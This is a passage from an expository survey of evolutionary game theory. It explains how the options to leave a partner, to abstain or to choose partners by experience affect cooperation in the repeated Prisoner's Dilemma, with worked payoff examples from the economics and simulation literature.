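| Early cooperators' share of the pool | Early cooperators earn | Late cooperators earn |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 44.6 | 50.1 |
| 75% | 53.2 | 52.0 |
| 98% | 54.9 | 58.2 |

Late cooperators earn more at both ends of the table, and early cooperators earn more in the middle. This could not happen if every partnership lasted equally long, because each type's average earnings plotted against α would then be a straight line, and two different straight lines cross at most once.

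Here both averages curve because good and bad matches last for different lengths of time. An early cooperator's match with a late cooperator lasts one round, while a match with another early cooperator lasts about ten. When late cooperators are rare, these bad rounds hardly affect the early cooperator's average. As they become common, an early cooperator returns to the pool more often and is more likely to meet another late cooperator each time, so its average falls faster and faster.

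A late cooperator gains from meeting an early one, but only for one round. If the pool still contains many late cooperators, its next match may well be with one of them and last about ten rounds. A late cooperator can exploit one early cooperator after another only when almost everyone in the pool is an early cooperator, and its average then rises steeply towards 60.

The two curves cross at about 54% and again a little below 90%. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara give approximate values of 50% and 88%. As in the 2014 model, the upper crossing is stable and the lower one is a threshold. Below the threshold, early cooperators die out and eventually everybody waits a round. At the stable mixture, early cooperators make up about 98% of all players, a larger share than in the pool.

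Both types then average about 54.4 per round. An early cooperator who cheats a reliable partner gains 5 at once. But the partnership would have lasted about nine more rounds at 55 each, while a fresh start yields an average of only 54.4. The total loss is about 5.8, which is more than the gain. If there were no late cooperators, a fresh start would also yield 55 per round, and the cheater would lose nothing by starting over.

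Late cooperators exploit others and break up partnerships, so a population that includes them earns 54.4, slightly less than the 55 it would earn if everyone cooperated immediately. But universal immediate cooperation is not an equilibrium. The best equilibrium in which everybody uses the same strategy has one opening round of defection and yields 49.6, far less than the population with late cooperators.

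Whenever such a mixture of early and late cooperators exists, everyone in it earns more than they would in a population of only late cooperators. A late cooperator's average payoff rises with the share of early cooperators, and in the mixture both types earn the same. Most partnerships in the mixture skip the opening round of defection, which is impossible when everyone cooperates late.

This two-type mixture requires the gain from cheating to be small. In the running example, late cooperators earn more than early ones at every value of α, however long players live. By the same calculation, the two types can coexist in a donation game only if the benefit is at least 5.8 times the cost.

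Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara also consider larger, less demanding mixtures, in which players may wait any number of rounds before cooperating. These types can all earn the same only if the share who stop waiting is the same in every round: a share α of all players cooperates at once, a share α of the rest waits one round, a share α of those still left waits two, and so on. This is because a player who has just waited through a round with a partner faces the same choice as in the round before, whether to cooperate now or wait once more. For both options to give the same payoff in every round, the chance that the partner is about to cooperate must also be the same in every round.

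In the running example, such a mixture is possible at a lifetime of 50. About 65% of the pool cooperates at once, and everyone averages 2.94. The 2014 mixture of leave-if-cheated players and defectors has the same figures, because in both cases an early cooperator's payoff depends only on how many partners open with defection. The proof of stability is weaker here than for two types, because Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara assume without proof that a disturbed population soon returns to some mixture of the same form.

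The late cooperators also explain why the 2014 mixture is open to invasion. A late cooperator earns the same as a selective defector against leave-if-cheated players and defectors, but it does better against another late cooperator because the two stay together and start to cooperate.

### Other ways to make a fresh start costly

Suppose that starting a new partnership lowers a player's payoff by F compared with being in an established one, and that a partnership has probability q of surviving each round. A player who cheats and moves on gains T − R but loses F, unless the old partnership was about to end anyway. Cheating therefore brings no net gain when qF is at least T − R. Honest players also lose F whenever a partner dies, which lowers everyone's average payoff to R − (1 − q)F, so the best F is the smallest one that deters cheating.

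In the running example at a lifetime of 50, F must be at least 1.04, and the highest possible average is 2.96. An opening round of mutual defection lowers a player's payoff by 2, about twice the minimum, so its average is slightly lower, at 2.92. Economists have studied several other sources of such a loss.

The best-known deterrent is unemployment. Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, consider workers whose employers cannot observe effort perfectly and can at worst fire those they catch shirking. With full employment, a fired worker immediately finds another job at the same wage and loses nothing, so everyone shirks.

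A single firm could prevent this by paying more than its competitors, because its workers would then have something to lose. But every firm has the same reason to raise wages. Once they all have, no job pays better than another, but firms hire fewer people at the higher wage, and a fired worker has to wait for a new job. The lowest wage at which workers do not shirk is

unemployment benefit + cost of effort + (cost of effort / detection rate) × (job loss rate / unemployment rate + interest rate).

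As the unemployment rate approaches zero, this wage grows without limit, so the model cannot have both full employment and honest work. Higher benefits also raise the required wage because they make dismissal less of a penalty. A higher rate of job loss has the same effect, because a worker who will soon lose the job anyway has less to lose by being fired. Shapiro and Stiglitz assume that all workers are alike, so the next employer learns nothing about a worker from a dismissal. Players in the matching pool likewise lack information about new partners.

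Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara show that the same device works in their model. Suppose a player in the pool fails to find a partner in a given round with probability u. If u is high enough, everybody can cooperate from the first round. When a round alone pays the same as mutual defection, the condition for a donation game comes to

u × q ≥ c/b.

At a lifetime of 50, u must be at least 35% in the running example, which means a player spends on average about half a round alone between partners. This is equivalent to Enquist and Leimar's search-time condition, with τ = u/(1 − u) and Θ = 1/(1 − q). The time it takes to find a new victim deters a free rider in the same way that the time it takes to find a new job deters a worker who could be fired. Nobody designed these delays as deterrents, and better matching technology would weaken their effect by shortening them.

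Partners can also create the cost of starting a relationship themselves. *Gift Giving and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Carmichael and MacLeod, 1997) proposes that the custom of giving gifts at the start of a relationship does this. Its model predicts that people may choose gifts with little practical use. If gifts were worth as much to the recipient as they cost the giver, two partners who exchanged them would come out even, and starting over would cost nothing. One advantage of gifts over rounds of mutual defection is that people can adjust a gift's value. In the running example, with a lifetime of 50, a gift that costs the giver 1.04 and is worth nothing to the recipient would be just enough to deter cheating and moving on.

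Kranton (1996), in *The Formation of Cooperative Relationships*, treats reduced payoffs at the start of a relationship as a bond that each partner posts. Kranton also points out that two new partners would both be better off skipping the bond, as long as everyone else still requires one. They could cooperate at once, and the prospect of having to post a bond with the next partner would still deter them from cheating. But if every pair reasons this way, nobody posts a bond and the deterrent disappears.

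Two partners are similarly tempted to skip the trust-building phase, but neither can do so alone. A player who cooperates in the opening round earns S and loses the partner, so both would have to agree in advance. A signal exchanged when they meet might make this possible.

In Kranton's model, new partners no longer want to skip the bond if each is unsure enough about how much the other values the future, because skipping it would mean trusting someone who may be planning to cheat.

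Ghosh and Ray (1996), in *Cooperation in Community Interaction Without Information Flows*, model a population in which some players are myopic, caring only about the present, and others are patient enough to cooperate. Players can't tell at first which kind a new partner is, so relationships begin with a testing phase, and cooperation follows if the partner passes. Ray credits the myopic players with making cooperation possible, because they make starting a new relationship less rewarding for everyone else. A patient player who cheats has to return to a pool that includes myopic players and begin testing again.

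The opening phase therefore also screens partners in this model, which it does not do in that of Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara, where all trust-building players in a uniform population are alike. Rob and Yang's *Long-Term Relationships as Safeguards* (2006) also studies a population with different types, in which players leave immediately after a defection and ignore past experience when they meet a new partner. Some players always defect, some always cooperate, and the rest maximise their own payoffs. The permanent defectors make a good partner worth keeping and give the payoff-maximisers a reason to cooperate from the first round, to show that they are not defectors.

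Both models assume that there are bad partners. In the mixture of early and late cooperators, by contrast, all players have the same payoffs and expected lifetimes, and the partners who make it risky to start over with someone new persist because they earn as much as everyone else.

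## Does the option to leave still help when any strategy can evolve?

The option to leave makes it impossible for everyone to cooperate from the first round, but it helps cooperators find and keep each other. Which effect is stronger depends on the strategies in the population. Most of the researchers discussed so far either allowed a limited set of strategies or worked out which populations are stable, without asking how often evolution leads to them. Graser and colleagues simulated populations in which practically any strategy can appear, with and without the option to leave.

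### Strategies as small machines

In these simulations, each strategy is a finite automaton, a set of numbered states that each have one action (cooperate, defect or leave). A player begins every partnership in state 1, which cannot be a leaving state, and the partner's move in each round determines the next state. Tit-for-Tat needs two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting. The trust-building strategy with one opening round of defection needs three. The player defects in state 1, cooperates in state 2 until the partner defects, and then moves to state 3 and leaves.

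Mutations add or delete states, change the action in a state, or change which state follows which. Enough of these changes can turn any automaton into any other, and a large enough automaton can approximate any strategy. One mutation may combine several changes, because a variant that would benefit from leaving is sometimes several changes away from the strategy everyone uses. Graser and colleagues got qualitatively the same results with other mutation procedures.

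The population has 100 players. Occasionally a newcomer replaces one of them and copies a member of the population, chosen with a probability proportional to its payoff in the last round. About one mutation occurs for every 250 replacements. With b = 3, the payoffs are those of the running example. In the version without leaving, automata can only cooperate or defect, and the game becomes the ordinary repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with pair continuation probability q.

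### How much more cooperation?

Graser and colleagues ran both versions with q ranging from 0.01 to 0.95, b ranging from 1 to 6, and c fixed at 1. Averaged over this grid, cooperation was 42% higher in relative terms with the option to leave. Even at the most favourable point on the grid, players cooperated only 78.5% of the time on average.

The 42% depends on where the grid stops. The relative difference between the two versions is smaller at high values of b, so ending the grid at b = 5 would raise the figure and ending it at b = 7 would lower it somewhat. Graser and colleagues call their choice of 6 somewhat arbitrary and attach no deeper meaning to the exact number. More than a third of the grid also lies below q = c/b, where neither version has a cooperative equilibrium. At every point they tried, cooperation was at least as high with the option to leave as without it, which is a sturdier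 result than the 42%.

### Why no strategy lasts

Cooperation stays well below 100% partly because cooperative populations eventually collapse. For example, among Tit-for-Tat players who cannot leave, unconditional cooperators can spread by chance and allow defectors to invade. With b = 3 and q = 0.8, a defector's average payoff per round is 1.6 against Tit-for-Tat but 4 against an unconditional cooperator, so defection spreads once unconditional cooperators exceed 58% of the population.

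García and van Veelen (2018), in *No strategy can win in the repeated prisoner's dilemma*, use this sequence to explain indirect invasion, in which a harmless variant spreads by chance and lets another strategy invade profitably. A single harmless newcomer in a population of 100 has a 1% chance of taking over, so an indirect invasion can take a long time, but no cooperative population is safe from one. Cooperation depends on a threat that nobody has to carry out while everybody cooperates, so players who have lost the ability to punish do as well as the rest. Graser and colleagues prove that the same is true when the threat is to leave.

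It is therefore hard to predict how much cooperation to expect from knowing which populations are neutrally stable, and there are also too many such populations to narrow the prediction. By the folk theorem, if players cannot leave and q is high enough, any pair of feasible payoffs that gives both players at least P can arise in equilibrium. *Stable strategies in repeated games with endogenous separation* (Izquierdo Millán and Izquierdo Millán, 2026) proves a folk theorem for games in which players can leave. The average level of cooperation depends on how long a population spends in each of its possible equilibria.

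Populations of defectors also collapse through indirect invasion. If players cannot leave, one such invasion begins with suspicious Tit-for-Tat, which defects in the first round and then copies the partner. Among defectors these players always defect, so they can spread by chance. If they take over, a newcomer can start cooperating, and its partner will copy it from the next round. The newcomer loses 1 in the first round and gains 2 in every later one, so in the running example it comes out ahead only if q is above 1/3.

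The option to leave adds another way for a population to escape defection. Players who defect and leave earn 1 per round among defectors, just like those who defect and stay, so they too can take over by chance. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara showed that trust-building players can then invade even when very rare, because only another trust-building player stays after the opening round. They average 1 + 2q per round with each other, which exceeds 1 whenever q is above zero. A low q makes the gain small, but they have no initial loss to make up.

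In the running example, however, the cooperation that follows doesn't last if q is 1/3 or less, because no opening phase is then long enough to deter cheating. This way out of defection makes a real difference only if cooperation can survive afterwards.

With q fixed at 0.9, Graser and colleagues measured how long populations of defectors lasted before a more cooperative strategy displaced them. On average, this happened sooner when players could leave. Populations kept falling back into complete defection with or without the option, so getting out of it sooner raised average cooperation.

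### Leaving or defecting as a punishment

Cooperative populations can also last longer when players punish by leaving. To see why, compare two strategies that both open with one round of defection and then cooperate. If the partner later defects, a trust-building player leaves, while a "grim" player stays and defects for the rest of the partnership. Suppose each strategy separately faces unconditional defectors who never leave, with b = 3 and q = 0.8. The average payoffs per round are:

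| Defectors' share of population | Trust-building players earn | Defectors among them earn | Grim players earn | Defectors among them earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 0 | 2.60 | 2.33 | 2.60 | 1.48 |
| 25% | 2.30 | 1.58 | 2.16 | 1.36 |
| 50% | 2.06 | 1.35 | 1.72 | 1.24 |
| 90% | 1.31 | 1.09 | 1.02 | 1.05 |

A rare defector does much better among trust-building players, who release it to cheat somebody else.

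As defectors become more common, leaving sorts players by type more strongly. When each type makes up half the population, trust-building players spend 74% of their rounds with each other, and defectors spend 74% of theirs with other defectors. Grim players and defectors stay mixed, so each type spends half its rounds with the other. Graser and colleagues emphasise that this sorting holds down the defectors' payoffs, but in the running example its effect on the cooperators matters more. Defectors still earn slightly more than they would among grim players, but trust-building players gain far more by getting away from defectors.

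The sorting also lets cooperators beat defectors from a smaller starting share of the population. Grim players need at least 12.5%, whereas trust-building players need only about 5%.

Leaving helps because players can find a different partner, not just because they start again. *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) studies pairs who stay together but restart the game whenever their moves differ. By its formula, with the same payoffs and future payoffs discounted by a factor of 0.8 per round, players who defect once and then cooperate must outnumber defectors by five to three before they do better than defectors. Such a player, when matched with a defector, is cheated every second round and never meets anyone else.

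When leaving is possible, a population can contain both trust-building and grim players, who compete directly. A grim player who stays with a defector earns 1 per round. Leaving is better if a trust-building player can expect to average more than 1, which is true in the running example unless defectors make up more than 91% of the matching pool. But defectors never average less than 1, so whenever staying is better, both kinds of cooperator do worse than defectors. Graser and colleagues prove this for every b and q, and for opening phases of any length. The comparison is generous to grim players, since a defector who left after cheating would escape their punishment.

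### Why the mutation rate matters

Indirect invasion also involves non-punishers, who defect in the first round and then cooperate whatever the partner does. They earn as much as trust-building or grim players until a defector appears.

With b = 3 and q = 0.8, a rare defector among grim players can start to spread only when non-punishers exceed 58% of the population. Among trust-building players, 11% is enough, because the defector moves on after each cheat and eventually meets a non-punisher, who never leaves. Yet defectors are less likely to take over among trust-building players. They spread mainly at the expense of non-punishers, who keep losing to them, whereas trust-building players leave after losing one round. As the non-punishers disappear, the defectors have fewer partners to exploit and decline as well. Graser and colleagues find that when players can leave, defectors can take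 over completely from fewer starting points, and failed invasions remove more of the non-punishers, so fewer remain for the next invasion to exploit.

All of this requires defectors to arrive while some punishers are left. If mutations are extremely rare, each new strategy either takes over or dies out before another appears. A defector that arrives after non-punishers have taken over meets only non-punishers, so how their predecessors punished makes no difference. Punishing by leaving then resists indirect invasion no better than punishing by defecting.

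The main simulations were far from that extreme. A harmless variant that takes over a population of 100 needs about 10,000 replacements. At one mutation per 250 replacements, about 40 other mutants appear in that time. Graser and colleagues also calculated the long-run behaviour of a population of 40 containing only trust-building players, grim players, non-punishers and defectors. More frequent mutation increased the time the population spent with trust-building players relative to grim players, until mutations became so frequent that payoffs hardly mattered.

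García and van Veelen argue that in repeated games without the option to leave, every equilibrium can collapse, however sophisticated its strategies are. They therefore expect cooperation to depend more on how new strategies arise than on the players' cognitive abilities. The size of the benefit from leaving may also depend on how people or animals come up with new behaviour, which is harder to measure than b or q.

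### How long an opening phase evolves?

Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara's result left open how long players would wait before cooperating, since any opening phase long enough to deter cheats is an equilibrium. Indirect invasion can shorten the wait. At q = 0.8 in the running example, one round of mutual defection is enough to deter cheats. If everybody instead waits five rounds, they average 1.66. Players who would return earlier cooperation earn the same, so they can spread by chance. If they take over, a newcomer who starts cooperating in round 4 and gives the partner one round to follow averages 1.72. Only the shortest sufficient opening phase cannot be invaded by newcomers of this kind.

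Russell and colleagues reach a less favourable conclusion with their restarting pairs. They find that populations are more likely to settle on long opening phases than on the shorter ones that would give everyone higher payoffs. A player who rarely cooperates early loses little to defectors. A strategy that opens with nine rounds of defection does better than unconditional defection once it makes up 14% of the players using either strategy, compared with 62.5% for a strategy that opens with one.

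The two results differ partly because the models allow different strategies. In Russell and colleagues' model, each player follows a fixed sequence of moves, and any disagreement restarts the sequence. Players can't respond to a partner's early cooperation by cooperating too, so they can't shorten the wait indirectly.

### When players make mistakes

Graser and colleagues assume that players never defect by accident. Mistakes matter because they set off punishments meant for cheats, and some punishments reduce payoffs more than others. Suppose q = 0.8 and one of two cooperating grim players defects by mistake. They can expect four more rounds together, in which each now earns 1 instead of 3, so each loses 8 in total. If two trust-building players make the same mistake, they separate and each goes through another opening round with somebody new. Each loses 2 in that round, but only if the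 old partnership would have lasted another round, so the expected loss is 1.6. A player who overlooked the mistake would avoid even that loss.

Wilson and Wu (2016) argue that where mistakes or bad outcomes are inevitable however hard people try, punishing a partner within the relationship can be better than leaving, because it allows the partners to forgive and go back to cooperating. For example, couples argue and reconcile, and businesses win back customers with discounts after a complaint.

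But a player who overlooks mistakes can be cheated deliberately, and whether forgiveness or leaving wins out again depends on how strategies evolve. *Repeated prisoner's dilemma with errors and option to leave* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Boyd, 2025) simulates this evolution with strategies that remember one round. Each strategy specifies a first move (cooperate or defect) and a response (cooperate, defect or leave) to each of the four outcomes of the last round. That makes 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 162 strategies, or 32 if nobody can leave. In *ES-1-outcome (Endogenous Separation conditioned on the previous outcome)*, their description of the program, an error makes a player choose the opposite of the intended move. Players revise their strategies only after outside events have broken up their partnership. Most then copy successful strategies, and a few experiment by changing a single response.

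When outside events rarely broke up partnerships, the option to leave significantly increased cooperation and made it more robust. Tit-for-Tat and other classical strategies that support cooperation between fixed partners nearly disappeared at moderate rates of error and experimentation. So did Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, which repeats its last move after earning T or R and changes it after earning P or S.

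The option to leave therefore still helps when players make mistakes, at least when memories are short and partnerships last. A strategy that includes leaving can also forgive some outcomes. One of the 162 strategies, for example, leaves a partner who has cheated it, but stays and cooperates after a round in which both defected. With one round of memory, however, a player can't treat a partner's first defection in twenty rounds differently from its third in a row, as a person might do to tell an accident from a habit.

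Even for players who cannot leave, the effect of mistakes depends on the strategies allowed. In *Repeated prisoner's dilemmas with errors*, Graser and van Veelen (2024) let automata evolve. At error rates close to zero, they find that forgiveness and cooperation first rise and then fall as errors become more common. In *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025), by contrast, players react only to the partner's last move and never randomise, and even the smallest error rate removes the advantage of repetition. Automata can encode longer and more forgiving responses, which may explain the difference.

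### Several partners, costs and neighbours

In Graser and colleagues' model, each player has exactly one partner and can replace that partner immediately. If players could have several partners at a time, cooperators might keep many while defectors ended up with none, which Graser and colleagues expect would strengthen the effect of partner choice. Players might also treat partners differently, cooperating with a reliable one and defecting against another. Most existing models with several partners exclude this possibility by requiring a player to make the same move towards all of them.

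Leaving is also free. A cost would make it less attractive to cheat and move on, but also to escape from a cheat or to leave a good partner over a mistake. *Games with Costly Endogenous Separation* (Gutiérrez-Mielgo, Izquierdo Millán and Izquierdo Millán) studies the equilibria of games with such a cost.

New partners know nothing about each other's past behaviour, although some information about it would probably make cooperation more rewarding. The population also has no structure, so anyone in the matching pool can meet anyone else, and newcomers can copy any player. Where players meet and copy only their neighbours, cooperators may already be surrounded by other cooperators before anyone leaves, and a player who leaves may have few other partners to choose from.

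## What happens when players can decline to play at all?

A player who declines the game takes a fixed payoff instead of looking for another partner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two readings of this choice: the player may prefer to act alone, like a baboon that grooms itself instead of trading grooming with a partner, or may sit out in the hope of a better partner later. The standard version, the optional Prisoner's Dilemma, fits the first reading better because sitting out does not lead to a better partner.

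Call the fixed payoff O. It lies between P and R, and both players receive it if either of them abstains. With O = 2, the running example becomes:

| Payoff to the player who | Partner cooperates | Partner defects | Partner abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperates | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| defects | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| abstains | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Defecting is no longer always the best choice, because abstaining is better against a defector. Mutual defection is therefore not an equilibrium. Mutual abstention is an equilibrium, but only a weak one, because a player whose partner abstains gets 2 whatever they do.

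Cooperators, defectors and abstainers can displace one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. A defector among cooperators earns 4 while they earn 3, and an abstainer among defectors earns 2 while they earn 1. A lone cooperator among abstainers earns the same 2 as everyone else, but two cooperators who meet earn 3.

### Why the cycle stops when anyone can meet anyone

Szabó and Hauert, in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma games with optional participation*, find that when players meet at random, such a population always stops cycling and ends up with only abstainers, whom they call loners.

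The running example shows why. Let s be the share of the population that takes part, and f the cooperators' share of those who do. Cooperators and defectors meet abstainers equally often and earn 2 each time. Whenever they meet someone who does take part, the defector earns 1 more. The replicator equation then gives

df/dt = −s f (1 − f),

so f can only fall. Cooperators sometimes gain on abstainers, but they never gain on defectors.

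Players who take part average 1 + 2f when they meet each other. This exceeds 2 as long as more than half of them cooperate, so participation first grows and then shrinks. Combining the two movements gives

s / (1 − s) = K f (1 − f),

where K depends on the starting point. Suppose 1% of the population takes part and 99% of that group cooperates. Participation rises to about 20%, by which time half of those taking part are defectors, and then falls back towards zero. The population gets a single burst of cooperation. Another one would need a new group of participants, nearly all of them cooperators, to appear by mutation or chance.

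Szabó and Hauert note that the cycle can continue in public goods games, where group members pay into a common fund that grows and is then shared out, but only if groups have more than two members. Unlike a pair, a larger group can keep playing as people drop out. As it shrinks, each contributor gets back more of their own contribution, until contributing pays for itself.

### Why it continues on a lattice

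Szabó and Hauert also placed players on a square grid, where each played with its four nearest neighbours and added up the payoffs. Occasionally a player compared its total with a random neighbour's and usually copied that neighbour if it had done better. The payoffs were R = 1, P = S = 0 and O = 0.3, with T between 1 and 2.

When the temptation payoff T was below about 1.03, abstainers died out, and cooperators and defectors coexisted in patches. At higher values of T, all three strategies survived. An abstainer always earns 1.2 from its four neighbours, while a cooperator with one cooperating neighbour and three abstaining ones earns 1.9. Cooperators can therefore spread into an area of abstainers, as long as no defectors are nearby. Defectors follow them in, and abstainers replace the defectors once there are few cooperators left to exploit. Because different parts of the grid are at different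 stages of this cycle, some cooperators always survive to spread again. With random matching, any defector can meet any cooperator, so the share of cooperators falls everywhere at once.

Raising T, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, made defectors rarer and abstainers more common. Defectors wiped out cooperators faster, which made them vulnerable to invasion by abstainers sooner.

Having only a few neighbours is not enough to keep the cycle steady. Szabó and Hauert repeated the simulations on a network where each player still had four neighbours but the links were random. When T was above about 1.49, the three strategies rose and fell across the whole network, and above about 1.82 these swings grew until one strategy disappeared. At T = 1.8, with a million players, about 87% of runs ended with only abstainers and 13% with only defectors. Random links make it harder for cooperators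 to form clusters and easier for defectors to reach them.

On the grid, players earned more on average than the abstainers' fixed income, so the chance to play benefited the population, though they earned far less than they would have under full cooperation. These payoffs somewhat favor cooperators because P = S, so a player who meets a defector loses nothing by cooperating, whereas in the running example it loses 1.

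### Do cooperators decline less often?

Orbell and Dawes (1993) argue in *Social-Welfare, Cooperators Advantage, and the Option of Not Playing the Game* that letting people decide each time whether to play can favour cooperators. If people who intend to cooperate are more willing to play than people who intend to defect, cooperators will meet each other more often and may even earn more than defectors.

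Suppose that 60% of people in the running example intend to cooperate, and that cooperators agree to play 90% of the time but defectors only 20%. A game takes place only if both agree. The average payoffs per encounter, including those in which nobody plays, are:

| | Everyone must play | Anyone may decline |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators | 1.80 | 2.34 |
| Defectors | 2.80 | 2.20 |
| Everyone | 2.20 | 2.29 |

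Cooperators come out ahead because they play four and a half times as many games as defectors, not because they find better partners. In the games that take place, 87% of partners cooperate for both types of player, and a defector still earns 1 more per game than a cooperator.

Orbell and Dawes also argue that the option to decline makes the group as a whole better off, because mutual cooperation produces the most wealth. In the running example, whether the group gains depends on how many people intend to cooperate. If 90% did, and people agreed to play at the same rates as before, the option would lower the average payoff from 2.80 to 2.66, because people would miss too many good games.

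It is puzzling that cooperators would be more willing to play, because self-interest would make defectors at least as willing if both types had the same expectations of their partners. With O = 2, a cooperator gains by playing only if the partner's chance of cooperating is above two thirds, whereas a defector gains if it is above one third. *Do Cooperators Exit More Readily than Defectors?* likewise predicts that, if people maximise their earnings, cooperators will be more likely than defectors to leave a group when they have the option. In its experiments, however, cooperators left no more often than defectors.

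Orbell and Dawes's explanation is that people judge others by themselves. Someone who intends to cooperate expects others to do the same and so sees less risk in playing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises their earlier model, from 1991, as showing that cooperators can earn more than defectors if they are substantially more likely to expect cooperation and if enough potential partners actually cooperate.

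In Orbell and Dawes's 1993 experiments, average earnings were higher when people could decline to play, and intending cooperators did better relative to intending defectors. Orbell and Dawes attribute this to the cooperators' greater willingness to play, and found no sign that cooperators could recognise and avoid defectors. According to the Encyclopedia, cooperators earned more than defectors only under some conditions.

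*Trust, Social Categories, and Individuals* (Orbell, Dawes and Schwartz-Shea, 1994) describes two experiments that make the same comparison. The experimenters first paid each participant $20 for filling in a questionnaire, so that everyone had money to lose. Groups of six then sat around a room without talking, and each person made one decision about each of the other five. The payoffs differed from game to game. Someone who exploited all five partners would win another $20, and someone exploited by all five would lose everything. In 18 groups people had to play, and in another 18 they could opt out, in which case neither partner won or lost anything.

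People who could opt out agreed to play about two thirds of the time. When they played, they cooperated about 55% of the time, compared with about 45% in the groups that had to play. If the option to decline did not change anyone's intentions, people who intended to cooperate must have been about one and a half times as likely to play as people who intended to defect. The option may have changed some people's intentions, though, and the comparison can't show whether it did because the two conditions involved different participants.

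A difference of this size would probably not have put cooperators ahead. In the two games with the largest possible losses, a cooperator gained by playing only if the partner's chance of cooperating was above 78%, and in the other three only if it was above 50%. For defectors, the minimum ranged from 20% to 50%. At a cooperation rate of 55%, defectors therefore gained by playing in all five games, while cooperators gained only slightly in three and lost money in two.

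Orbell and Dawes's argument therefore requires cooperators to be keener to play than their own earnings would justify, whether because they have different expectations or because they like cooperation itself. It also requires defectors to stay cautious even when caution lowers their earnings. In the example with 60% cooperators, a defector who agreed to play as often as cooperators do would average 2.90, more than anyone else. If people copied whoever earned the most, such defectors would spread.

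Cooperators also cannot count on spotting defectors. In *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, Myagkov and Orbell had students play five rounds with unknown partners and then choose partners from a group they could see. The choosers did worse than chance. Students who had never cooperated in those five rounds went unchosen only 7% to 8% of the time, compared with 21% to 23% for those who had cooperated most.

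### Abstaining after a defection

Cooperators can protect themselves better if they meet the same partner repeatedly and abstain only after a defection. *Evolutionary dynamics in repeated optional games* (Chen, Zhou and Wang, 2022) points out that most studies of repeated games assume that partners must play every round. John Batali and Philip Kitcher are among those who dropped this assumption. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they call a game "semi-optional" if players can only abstain, and "optional" if players can also signal that they are willing to play with a particular partner.

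In the semi-optional game, with fixed partners and pair continuation probability q, a player can cooperate until its partner defects and then abstain for the rest of the partnership. In a population of unconditional defectors, a single player of this type earns 0 in the first round and O in each later one, while defectors who meet each other earn 1 in every round. The abstaining player does better than the defectors if q is above 1/O. A lone Tit-for-Tat player never makes up its first-round loss. Ashlock, Smucker and colleagues, in *Preferential Partner Selection in an Evolutionary Study of Prisoner's Dilemma*, credit Kitcher (1992) with a result of this kind, in which cooperators invade a population of defectors by refusing to play with those who have cheated them.

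Once such players are common, a defector who meets one earns 4 in the first round and O in every later one. To keep defectors out, q must be at least 1/(4 − O). The payoff for abstaining therefore affects the two conditions in opposite ways:

| Payoff for abstaining | One newcomer can invade defectors if q is above | An established population keeps defectors out if q is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
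| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2.5 | 0.40 | 0.67 |

A higher payoff for abstaining, O, makes it easier for cooperation to return after a collapse but weakens the deterrent against cheating. Tit-for-Tat needs a q of only 1/3 to keep out unconditional defectors, because after the first round a cheat earns 1 per round against it instead of O.

Cooperation can also recover without a newcomer who is willing to lose the first round. Players who always abstain do even better among defectors than such a newcomer, since they earn O from the start. If abstainers take over, players who cooperate until cheated can join them without earning less, and earn 3 whenever they meet each other. But these cooperators are as open to indirect invasion as Tit-for-Tat players.

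These calculations also assume that every player who opts out gets the same fixed payoff. In *Games Social Animals Play* (1999), Kitcher calls his own earlier analysis of opting out too simple. Among chimpanzees and bonobos, he argues, an animal's access to food and protection depends on its allies, and others watch how it behaves before accepting it as a partner. A weak animal may do best by accepting poor terms, because more partners will then choose it. For a young animal that needs allies to survive, O may be lower than P, which would make the option to abstain worthless.

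Even where abstaining is a real alternative, it only gets a population out of mutual defection. It doesn't keep defectors away from the cooperators who start to play again, so those cooperators need further protection, though it may not have to be strong. *The take-it-or-leave-it option allows small penalties to overcome social dilemmas* finds that in group games with voluntary participation, small penalties on defectors establish cooperation however few cooperators there are at the start, and at a fraction of what it would cost if everyone had to take part.

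## What happens when players choose partners by experience?

In the models so far, a player who leaves or abstains learns nothing about the next partner. In a small population, players can remember how each of the others has treated them, return to good partners and refuse bad ones. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma with Choice and Refusal of Partners* (Stanley, Ashlock and Tesfatsion, 1994) models this. All players belong to one small group, so a defector, unlike Rover, cannot find new victims elsewhere. Ashlock and colleagues simplified the model slightly in 1996 and studied it more extensively.

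### How players rate one another

Each player keeps a number for every other player, the payoff it expects from a game with them. All these expectations start at the same value. Each round then has four steps:

1. Each player offers a game to the player from whom it expects the most, as long as it expects at least a fixed minimum, the tolerance level. Chance decides ties.
2. Each player refuses offers from anyone below the tolerance level and must accept all others.
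3. Each pair that has agreed to play does so once, even if both made an offer. A popular player may have several games in one round.
4. Players update their expectations of everyone they have just dealt with:

new expectation = w × old expectation + (1 − w) × latest payoff.

The memory weight w lies between 0 and 1. The closer it is to 1, the more slowly players change their minds.

A player whose offer is refused receives a small refusal payoff, which also enters the update, so players gradually lose interest in those who turn them down. There is no penalty for refusing. A player who finds everyone intolerable neither makes nor accepts offers and receives an isolation payoff each round. Ashlock and colleagues call such players wallflowers.

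In the standard settings, the game's payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, the starting expectation is 3, w is 0.7 and the tolerance level is 1.6. The refusal payoff is 1, the same as for mutual defection, and the isolation payoff is 1.6.

### How many defections does a cooperator accept?

A cooperator that keeps meeting the same defector at first expects a payoff of 3. It earns 0 in the first game, so its expectation falls to 0.7 × 3 = 2.1, which is still above the threshold of 1.6. After a second game, its expectation falls to 0.7 × 2.1 = 1.47, and it refuses the defector from then on. In general, its expectation after n defections in a row is 3wⁿ, where w is 0.7 here.

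Two defectors take longer to give up on each other because they earn 1 per game instead of 0. Their expectations fall to 2.4, 1.98, 1.69 and 1.48, so they stop after four games. Other settings make players stricter or more lenient:

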